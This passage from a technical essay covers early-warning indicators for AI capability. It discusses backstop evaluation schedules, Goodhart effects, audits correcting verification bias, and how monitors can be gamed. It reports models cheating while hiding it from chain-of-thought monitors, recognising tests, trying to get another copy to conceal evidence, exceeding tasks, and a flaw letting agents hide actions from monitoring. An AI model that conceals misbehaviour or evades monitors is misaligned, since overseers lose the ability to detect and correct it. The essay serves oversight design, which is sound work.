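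If the indicator doesn't rise when the danger does, no reading will reach the alert level, and the delay will have no upper limit even if the developer takes a reading every hour. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that even CUSUM takes far longer to detect a change when an adversary who knows its false-alarm setting keeps the change small enough.

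Only a backstop evaluation guarantees a latest date in this case. Random audits may find the crossing earlier, but their timing depends on chance. Suppose the last full evaluation found the model b doublings below the critical level. If the next one starts V days later, takes 42 days and leads to a decision in another 14, the developer needs

V + 56 ≤ b × T

The following table gives the longest safe value of V.

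| Distance below the critical level | Doubling every 122 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 310 days | 211 days |
| 2 doublings | 188 days | 122 days |
| 1 doubling | 66 days | 33 days |
| Half a doubling | 5 days | Too late |

A six-month backstop is therefore reasonable for a model at least two doublings below the critical level, if capability doubles every four months. If it doubles every 89 days, the model would have to be at least 2.7 doublings below. Once a model is only half a doubling away, there is hardly time for another full evaluation, and the developer should apply the safeguards without waiting for one. Setting the date of the next backstop based on the result of the last one makes more sense than using the same interval for every model.

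The distance b is uncertain. METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. If the critical level were 640 minutes, the central estimate would put the model one doubling below it, but the upper limit would put the model above it. The developer should use the upper limit, even if some models then get no backstop interval and go straight to safeguards.

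Frequent backstops also need staff. A six-week evaluation every 66 days keeps one team busy for almost two-thirds of the year. At 33 days, each evaluation starts before the last one ends, so the developer needs a second team. METR's experience suggests that a schedule can easily slip without reserved staff. Each of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but broken infrastructure forces restarts, and people have to check whether the agent cheated. METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips a release. For example, it had published no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it last updated its results.

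METR can reasonably choose which models to study, but a developer that relies on backstops can't be selective, because skipping one removes the only limit on the delay before detection. If a backstop is late, the developer should treat the model as having reached the critical level, as in the response plan for missed deadlines.

### Inspection intervals in other fields

Maintenance engineers face a similar problem with wear. A failing bearing may vibrate measurably for weeks before it seizes. The P–F interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault (P, for potential failure) and the breakdown (F, for functional failure). Engineers have to inspect more often than once per interval, and a common rule of thumb is to inspect twice, which leaves at least half the interval for the repair.

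For an AI model, P is the alert level and F is the critical level. With a buffer of one doubling, the P–F interval is the doubling time. Confirming the rise, running the full evaluation and deciding take 70 days, which have to be subtracted from that interval. The developer can therefore wait at most 52 days between checkpoints for testing if capability doubles every 122 days, and at most 19 days if it doubles every 89. The rule of thumb is too lenient because, at a doubling time of 122 days, it allows 61 days between checkpoints and leaves only 61 days for the 70 days of work.

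Careful engineers also plan for the shortest P–F interval they are likely to see, because inspections timed to the average would miss many faults. An AI developer would similarly use the lower end of the confidence interval for the doubling time. At 104 days, the longest safe wait is 34 days. Engineers can look up how long thousands of similar bearings took to fail, but hardly any models have crossed a critical level, and the next one may improve faster than any before it.

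The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. It bases its timeliness goals on roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a bomb. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel (a state would first have to extract the plutonium), and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras, which cost much less than an inspection.

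The backstop table follows the same principle, with more frequent inspections when less work remains before the danger. But the time it takes to make a bomb part depends on chemistry and engineering, which change slowly. By contrast, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber skills by almost half in three months. An AI regulator would have to either revise any fixed intervals in law much more often than the IAEA does, or write the formula into the law instead.

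### Shortening the delay

Measuring the interval between readings by the amount of training, instead of by days, protects against sudden changes in training speed. Suppose a developer expects a training run to take 60 days and add one doubling. If it tests a checkpoint after every tenth of the planned computation, the model gains about 0.1 doublings between readings. If the developer doubles the number of processors, the run takes 30 days and the readings come every three days instead of every six. With a fixed 30-day interval, the next reading would come when the run was over.

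Some capability gains don't depend on the amount of training, so the developer should also take a reading after certain events, called event triggers. One example is a post-training run, after which Google does an assessment. Other triggers could be a new public scaffold, a larger token budget, access to a new tool, a change in training method, or an incident that the current tests did not predict. After such an event, the wait for a reading falls from as much as 30 days to about one day. Somebody has to notice the event, so one person should be responsible for watching for new scaffolds and tools.

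Faster readings do not shorten the 56 days of evaluation and decision, which is nearly as long as the whole training run in this example. The developer can keep the model from improving during that time by pausing training at the flagged checkpoint. Capability then grows for only the first 44 of the 100 days, which is 0.49 doublings even if it doubles every 89 days. If the developer holds back only the release, the model may keep improving inside the company, but outsiders cannot use it while the evaluators work.

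In the earlier example, the indicator raised 28 alarms, and about two in three were false. If the developer held a training run for 56 days after each alarm, it would lose more than four years of training time in total across its runs. It could reserve long holds for its largest runs and for models that two indicators flag, and let the others keep training and delay only their release. Holding a new model also doesn't protect anyone from an older model that is already public, or from better tools for using that older model.

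OpenAI has shown that a large developer can do this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to deploy, after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

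### The 25 days of Astra

OpenAI's work on Astra is a rare public example of how long the evaluation and decision take. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability, and designated it Critical 25 days later, on 1 September. If the first two parts of the delay took 44 days, as in the worked example, the total would be 69 days, which is within a buffer of one doubling even if the doubling time is 89 days.

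Part of the work was making a harder test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. A developer that expects its tests to saturate can prepare harder ones in advance so this work doesn't add to the delay.

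An evaluation that clears a model may take longer than 25 days, because evaluators who find no working attack must keep trying until they are confident that better elicitation wouldn't change the result.

OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls by 7 August, so its delay before acting was much shorter than its delay before reaching a conclusion. A developer should record both delays.

The 25 days also exclude any time between Astra crossing the critical level and 7 August. OpenAI could estimate that time by running the finished evaluation on Astra's earlier checkpoints, starting with the last one before the August readings.

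## Keeping the indicator from being gamed or trained away

An indicator that agreed with every past full evaluation can still stop giving warnings while the danger remains. This can happen in four ways:

- The developer keeps selecting the checkpoints with the lowest readings.
- Training rewards the model for producing a low reading.
- The model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- The company arranges its work so that its models stay below the alert level.

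People can game the indicator without intending to. A team that releases its best-scoring checkpoint is doing its job, and a manager who wants to avoid a six-week full evaluation can sincerely believe that a new model is only a minor update.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, applies Goodhart's observation to AI.

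In the *regressional* variant, someone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats without saving lives. In the *adversarial* variant, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), adversaries try to game the measure.

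| How the warning disappears | Variant | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting checkpoints on the indicator | Regressional, or extremal with many candidates | A new measurement that played no part in the selection |
| Training for a low reading | Causal, and extremal as training continues | Taking the indicator out of the reward |
| Recognising a test | Adversarial, if the model does it in order to pass | Tests that resemble real use |
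| Staying under the trigger | Adversarial | Control of the test by someone else |

A model may behave better in tests without trying to pass them, because it has learned different habits for text that looks like a test. Even then, evaluators can't use its test results to predict what it will do elsewhere.

### Selecting the safest-looking checkpoint

Suppose a developer has ten candidate checkpoints at the end of training and releases the one with the lowest reading for deception. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the indicator's correlation with the true rate of deception is 0.7, the expected true rate is only 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations below the mean. The other 0.46 is error in the indicator, which the developer also selected for by choosing the lowest reading.

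For example, suppose the readings and the true rates both average 5%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The chosen checkpoint's reading will be about 3.5%, but its true rate will be about 3.9%. The gap grows with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Safer on the indicator | Safer in truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
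| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |

Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest reading still makes the model safer. Suppose the most deceptive tenth of checkpoints are dangerous, and the developer sets the alert level to flag the tenth with the highest readings. A checkpoint chosen at random has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the one with the lowest reading of ten has about a 0.2% chance. But the indicator would flag that checkpoint only if it flagged all ten, which would happen about once in ten billion times. So if the selected checkpoint is dangerous, the indicator will almost certainly not flag it.

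The developer can correct the expected value by multiplying the apparent improvement by the correlation. It can also retest the chosen checkpoint on new tasks. The second reading will be closer to the truth if the gap came from luck in the first set of tasks, but it will repeat the error if the indicator measures the wrong thing.

This calculation also assumes that very large errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how often large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Harm becomes possible when the gaps have a long tail, meaning extreme gaps are relatively common.

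Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest reading could favor dangerous checkpoints that conceal the danger. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has learned to do this and therefore gets a lower reading than any safe checkpoint. A developer who chose the lowest reading would pick such a checkpoint whenever the candidates included one, which is 9.6% of the time with ten candidates and 63% with 100, compared with 1% for a random choice. Testing the chosen checkpoint again would not help, because it would conceal the danger again.

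### Training that silences a monitor

Training can produce a model that gives a low reading, whereas selection chooses among existing models. One kind of monitor is a second model that reads a reasoning model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning written out before the answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a lower reward whenever such a monitor flagged its reasoning.

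The model trained with the penalty completed more programming tasks honestly and cheated less than an otherwise similar model trained without it. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. The monitor read only the reasoning, so one that also saw the model's actions might have caught more.

The following made-up figures show why a developer could mistake this for a success.

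| Share of episodes | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model cheats | 20% | 12% |
| Monitor flags the cheating | 18% | 0.6% |
| Model cheats unflagged | 2% | 11.4% |

The monitor's reading falls by 97% while cheating falls by 40%. A developer that only counts flags is better off, because the model cheats less often. But if someone steps in whenever the monitor raises a flag, the developer is worse off, because unflagged cheating has risen nearly sixfold.

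A monitor can also stop catching bad behaviour when nobody trains against it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines models trained with a misspecified reward, which favours something other than the stated task. In one task, the models learned to write up to three times the stated word limit, but their reasoning contained nothing that would lead the monitor to flag them. Most of the monitor's worst failures were misses of this kind.

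Replacing a weak monitor with a much newer model helped little. Each monitor's score was its sensitivity multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly left alone, so 90% on both would give 0.81. The newer model raised two versions of this score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. If the reasoning contains little evidence, a more capable monitor can't find much in it.

A fall in the number of warnings is therefore ambiguous. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model openly cheated and concealed misbehaviour. This somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models show far fewer of these problems, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR found this especially plausible because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another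 copy of itself to conceal evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of test episodes in which a model's reasoning showed signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. This shows that training can increase evaluation awareness, but one run isn't enough to tell how quickly it rises in general.

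A test-recognition rate of 20.6% would not by itself make an indicator useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of episodes in real use and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5% × 0.794, or about 4%. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.5%. An alert threshold of 3% would therefore be triggered at 20.6% recognition but not at 90%.

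Leaving out the episodes in which the model recognised the test may not fully correct for this, because the 20.6% counts only episodes with visible signs of recognition, and a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The remaining episodes may also be the least useful guide to dangerous behaviour, if the model most easily recognises the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm.

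The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels that block further work. Tracking this helps developers judge whether their other indicators still work. But penalising a model for mentioning tests can make this indicator unreliable too, because the model may stop mentioning tests it still recognises.

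### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly only during the test, so on the road the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. In results the International Council on Clean Transportation published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW X5 mostly met it on the road too, so the road test was not too hard for a diesel car.

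More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed every time. A regulator who checked the test on honest manufacturers' cars would have found that it worked well. Similarly, an AI indicator may work on every family of models except the one that has learned to recognise it.

After the road tests, Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The engineers who had detected the problem could not stop Volkswagen from selling its next models, but regulators could, and they refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015 and later put the number of affected cars worldwide at about 11 million.

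A language model could learn in training to behave differently when tested, without anyone designing it to do so as Volkswagen's engineers designed their software. This behaviour would be harder to find than Volkswagen's because there would be no separate piece of code to inspect. For AI, the closest equivalent of a road test is to examine records of real use, or to build tests from real tasks with the same tools and permissions that users have.

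### Staying under the trigger

A company can also keep an accurate indicator below its threshold by changing what it measures or when. Under Microsoft's one-third rule for fine-tuning, for example, two successive rounds that each used 30% of the base model's compute would not trigger an assessment if staff counted them separately, even though they total 60%. To prevent this, staff would have to count all the fine-tuning since the last full evaluation, much as Google compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated.

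Auditors can look for a pile-up of results just below the alert level. Suppose 40 readings lie within two points of it, and about half should lie on each side. The probability that 32 or more would fall below it by chance is about 1 in 11,000. If auditors find such a split, they have a reason to ask how staff chose those checkpoints. It does not prove that anyone cheated, because the company may, for instance, have stopped training runs early as a precaution.

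The scoring rule can matter even more. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
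| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. At the 89-day doubling time from METR's January estimates, that gap equals more than 13 months of growth. If the alert level were 20 hours and the critical level 40, the standard method would put the model below both levels, and the other two methods would put it above both.

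METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. The estimate of more than 270 hours is therefore probably much too high. But the standard method can make a model look too weak, because it gives no credit when a model cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

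A developer should therefore choose its scoring rule before the test and also publish the results under the alternative rules. If the model reaches the alert level under some rules but not others, it would be safest to treat the level as reached. A high rate of cheating can also be a warning about the model's behaviour. But METR notes that the rate depends partly on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so evaluators have to keep these the same to compare models.

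### Keeping the indicator out of training

The most direct protection is a rule against using the indicator's readings to calculate rewards. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines apply such a rule to reasoning. Under those guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work in reinforcement learning should not be able to access its chain of thought. Graders can still penalise cheating that shows up in the model's answer or actions.

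Large developers have found this rule hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which some of OpenAI's graders had been able to read the chains of thought of recent models. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error with a new system that scans training runs for this problem.

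Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an earlier error had already affected one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then. For a training system this complicated, the developer needs both a written rule and software that checks what each grader can read, ideally before a run starts.

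OpenAI concluded that its accident had probably done little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

The remaining concern is that these checks can't detect very rare effects. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower reward each time. That would be about 15 of every million episodes in the run (Redwood's post gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning it without any change in the general monitorability score. Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had led the models to suppress this kind of evidence.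 But a frontier training run is so large that even a tiny share of it may contain more training than most published experiments on the subject.

Redwood also warns against focusing only on this rule. Training that rewards particular answers can change the reasoning even if the grader never reads it, as in the word-limit experiment. Newer models may also inherit habits from the older models whose outputs they learn from. A developer therefore has to keep measuring whether its monitor still works. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

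A developer that keeps an indicator out of model selection also gives up the benefit of selecting with it. In the example of ten checkpoints, choosing the lowest reading cut the chance of a dangerous model from 10% to 0.2%. The developer could keep this benefit by selecting with one indicator and using another for warnings. If the second indicator also has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chosen checkpoint should read about 0.75 standard deviations safer than average on it (0.7 × 1.08). The second indicator can still flag the checkpoint if the selection went wrong.

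### Indicators in reserve

A *reserved indicator* is one the developer sets aside to check the others. The people who train and select models don't see its tasks or its results, so they can't fit a model to it by accident.

Comparing a reserved test with the everyday one can show whether the everyday test has become unreliable. Suppose both contain 300 tasks of equal difficulty, and a model scored 36% on each at first. After a year of corrections, it scores 28% on the everyday test and 36% on the reserved one. With 300 tasks each, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so an eight-point gap is just large enough to be statistically significant. Detecting a four-point gap would require about 1,200 tasks in each test.

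This comparison fails if both tests have the same weakness. For example, a model that has learned to recognise simulated company networks will recognise the reserved ones too. The reserved indicator should depend on different evidence, such as the model's actions when the everyday monitor reads its reasoning. But that evidence may be weaker. OpenAI found that a monitor was far more effective when it could read both the reasoning and the actions than when it saw only the actions.

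Reserved indicators also cost money, because evaluators have to validate them against the same few known crossings as any other indicator. Everyday decisions are worse too, since staff deliberately ignore information they have paid for.

Developers can replace an everyday indicator when the gap becomes too large. In the hospital example, the program can easily generate 100 new networks, so a model can't pass by remembering the old ones. But if the model has learned to pass that type of test, the developer needs a new type, and should run both types on several models before retiring the old one. If the tests overlap for six months, the developer has to pay for both, but it always has an indicator it understands.

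*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* recommends using several metrics and combining them with qualitative accounts. A developer could, for example, ask staff who use a new model every day what has surprised them. Their reports are hard to turn into a score, which also makes them hard to optimise for.

### Giving outsiders custody

A developer that keeps its own reserved indicator can always look at it early, for instance when a release is late. An outside organisation could instead hold the tasks, run them on checkpoints the developer supplies, and report only whether the model reached the alert level. The developer could not then train on the tasks or change the scoring rule afterwards.

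The outsider needs enough access to be sure it is testing the right model and seeing all of its behaviour. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from the monitor. An outsider with only the test questions would not have found this. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

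OpenAI's guidelines also recommend write-once storage for records of what agents do, so that nobody can change them later. This would let an outsider examine an incident without needing control of the system while it runs. However, it protects only the records that the system made.

Companies worry that outside staff could take secrets to competitors, so they limit what the staff can publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had to approve METR's post before METR could publish it. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

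Apollo Research's embedded pilot has somewhat better terms. According to the announcement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. One of the claims Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

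For an indicator, the outsider could usefully publish just a dated statement of whether a model reached the alert level, which contains no trade secrets. The outsider would have to send it to the safety committee and a regulator at the same time, so that the company could not hold it back.

### Acting on a warning without wearing it out

All of these protections restrict how a developer uses its indicator, but a warning is useless if nobody acts on it. A security tool alerted OpenAI two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. If a developer kept a warning secret from the people who could fix the problem, they couldn't act on it either.

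However, every correction passes information about the indicator into the next model. A yes-or-no decision can convey at most one bit, so a committee that decides once a month whether training may continue conveys at most 12 bits a year, enough in principle to pick one option out of 4,096. A penalty that depends on the indicator in each of a million training episodes can convey up to a million bits. Even a rare decision can reveal a lot, because staff who read the flagged episodes to understand what went wrong learn much more than one bit.

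Developers can choose corrections that don't depend on lowering the indicator's reading. While training the model it monitored in 2025, OpenAI saw two kinds of cheating spread to nearly all of its training environments. Staff fixed the bugs that allowed each kind, and the rate of cheating fell sharply. They used the warning to find the cause and didn't reward the model for reasoning that looked innocent. Pausing a run, restricting the model's access and starting a full evaluation are also fairly safe ways to act on an alarm.

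Some training against a monitor may still be worthwhile, since OpenAI's experiments suggest that light pressure can make a model more capable and better aligned. But it is hard to tell when the model starts to hide its intentions, so OpenAI recommends extreme caution even with light pressure and advises against strong pressure. A developer with no independent way to detect hidden cheating can't know when the pressure has become too strong, so it should leave the monitor out of the reward.

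Repeating the same test after each correction creates a milder version of the problem. Suppose an attempted fix has a 30% chance of removing a dangerous behaviour, a 10% chance of hiding it from the indicator and a 60% chance of doing neither. If the developer keeps trying until the indicator no longer flags the model, the chance that the behaviour is only hidden is 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. If a reserved indicator detects half of the hidden cases, a model that passes both tests has a 14% chance of still being dangerous. If it detects 90%, the chance is about 3%. These figures hold only while the team making the fixes learns nothing from the reserved results.

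OpenAI faces this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking the user. OpenAI hopes to create later versions by doing more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If those versions pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, the results will be weaker evidence of safety than a first-time pass, and OpenAI will need to confirm them with tests that played no part in the new training. It could also run full evaluations on randomly chosen checkpoints that no indicator flagged.

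## Random audits of what the indicator did not flag

If a developer runs full evaluations only on flagged cases, it will find only the crossings that the indicator flagged. The indicator's measured sensitivity will then be 100%, no matter how many crossings it misses. Medical statisticians call this error *verification bias*. A developer can correct for it by auditing a random sample of the unflagged cases, provided there are enough to sample from.

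### Verification bias

Doctors face verification bias when the definitive test is expensive or invasive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

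In most medical studies, a few patients with normal results also get the definitive test. The measured sensitivity is then below 100% but still too high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. Researchers were often unaware of it.

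The bias also makes false alarms look more common than they are, because the calculation leaves out most of the harmless cases that the indicator did not flag.

An audit that is weaker than the full evaluation can bring back some of the bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had angiography, the definitive test for a blood clot in the lung. For the other 74, the researchers relied on finding no evidence of a clot over time. If this substitute test misses some clots, the scan looks more accurate than it is. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it gave unflagged checkpoints a quick test with poor elicitation. The audit has to use the same tools, elicitation and graders as the full evaluation that follows an alarm.

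### Correcting the estimate

The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, weights each audited case by one over its chance of selection. If auditors test one unflagged case in 20, each miss they find stands for 20. The corrected sensitivity is

caught / (caught + Σ 1/πᵢ)

where the sum covers the misses that the audits found, and πᵢ is the chance that auditors would select case i.

Suppose a monitor scans 10,000 transcripts of a model's work and flags 200. Reviewers examine all 200 and find misbehaviour in 60. They also examine a random 5% of the other 9,800 and find it in two.

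| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 200 | 9,800 |
| Fully reviewed | 200 | 490 |
| Real cases found | 60 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated real cases | 60 | 40 |

Among the transcripts that reviewers examined, the monitor flagged 60 of 62 real cases, an apparent sensitivity of 97%. The corrected sensitivity is 60% (60 of 100). The false-alarm rate changes proportionally more, from an apparent 22% (140 of the 628 harmless transcripts reviewed) to 1.4% (140 of an estimated 9,900).

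The 60% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two misses found in the audit. One miss would have given an estimate of 75%, and three would have given 50%. The 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from about 6 to about 140, so the true sensitivity could be between 30% and 91%.

Cronin and Vickers found this instability in simulations too. They simulated 5,000 patients whose true condition they knew, then hid most of the definitive results, as a screening programme would. They did this five times with the same patients, and the number of misses still visible ranged from zero to four. After correction, a standard score for how well the test separates sick from healthy patients (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, compared with a true value of 0.75.

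The correction is most misleading when the audits find no misses, because there are then no misses to weight and the estimated sensitivity returns to 100%. In a study that Cronin and Vickers describe, a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a reported corrected sensitivity of 100%. It would have been 70% if one woman with a negative result had turned out to have the disease.

If the 490 audits in the monitoring example had found no misses, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate as high as 3/490 among the unflagged transcripts, or about 60 misses, as many as the monitor caught. The developer should therefore report the upper bound along with the estimate, and choose the number of audits based on the bound it needs. The following table gives the exact 95% bounds when the audits find no misses.

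| Share of unflagged cases audited | Audits | Misses still possible | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 58 | 51% |
| 10% | 980 | 28 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 13 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 4 | 94% |

If a reviewer needs half an hour per transcript, 490 audits take one person about six weeks and 1,960 take about six months.

### Auditing some cases more heavily

Auditors can get a better estimate from the same number of audits if they know where misses are likely. In *two-phase sampling*, they run the indicator on every case and the full evaluation on a random sample, with sampling rates that depend on the indicator's result. They then weight the sampled cases to correct for the unequal rates.

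In the example, 800 of the unflagged transcripts might score just below the alert level and the other 9,000 well below it. Reviewers could spend 240 of their 490 audits on the 800 and 250 on the 9,000. Each miss found just below the alert level would then count as 3.3 misses in the estimate, and each miss found well below it would count as 36. If 32 of the 40 true misses are just below the alert level, this split reduces the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses from 28 to 19.

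Favouring borderline cases leaves fewer audits for low-scoring transcripts, which is where a model that had learned to fool the monitor would appear. If 250 audits of the 9,000 low-scoring transcripts found nothing, more than 100 misses could remain among them. With equal audit rates, this group would have received 450 audits, and the upper bound would have been 58 misses. Favouring borderline cases makes sense only after earlier audits have shown that most misses are there.

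Auditors must know each transcript's chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero. If staff choose the sample by picking transcripts that look odd to them, nobody knows what weight to give a miss. Staff can still review transcripts they find odd, as long as they remove them from the pool before the random draw and give each a weight of one.

The pool also has to include cases the indicator never processed. Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring and found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. Auditors should sample from the raw logs, because a sample from the monitor's own records would have contained none of that traffic.

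### How the US tax authority recalibrates its score

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, to score tax returns and decide which to audit. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, says the agency tries to select returns in which its examiners are likely to find errors. This is a sensible use of examiners' time, but it produces poor data for improving the formula. If returns with a new kind of tax evasion get low scores, examiners will look at few of them, and the IRS won't learn that the scores should be higher.

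The IRS therefore also audits returns chosen to represent taxpayers in general. According to Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*, the agency used such a survey of 1988 returns to update the DIF formulas. It then relied on the 1988 data for 14 years. It had ended the survey programme amid cost overruns and complaints that the audits were intrusive, according to Laffie's *National Research Program*.

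The IRS meant the replacement, the National Research Program, to be gentler, with more cases handled without meeting the taxpayer. But Laffie reports that examiners chose face-to-face audits for nearly 90% of the first 46,007 cases and accepted only 5.5% of the returns as accurate at the outset. AI developers may also need in-depth reviews more often than they hope, because a short review of a transcript often isn't enough to tell whether the model did something wrong.

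An AI developer can't wait 14 years for new data when some benchmarks stop being useful within months. Even with the new programme, the IRS has updated its formula slowly. In a later report carried by Tax Notes, the inspector general recommends updating the DIF models more often. Special projects aimed at returns with large losses had been more productive than DIF, but the small-business division still used DIF to select most of its audits.

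People also have to believe that the draw is random. The IRS Commissioner and members of Congress requested the investigation reported in TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) after a media outlet reported that some taxpayers might not have been randomly selected for the research audits. A developer can prevent such doubts by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its case list before the draw, then selecting cases with a public random number that nobody could have known in advance. Anyone with access to the list can later repeat the draw.

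Outsiders can also use random audits to check the selection formula for other faults. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* describes researchers who studied why the IRS audited Black taxpayers at a different rate from others. They built their model of tax risk from random audits of people claiming a tax credit for low earners, because audits chosen by the agency's own algorithm would have carried its biases into the model.

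### Many transcripts, few models

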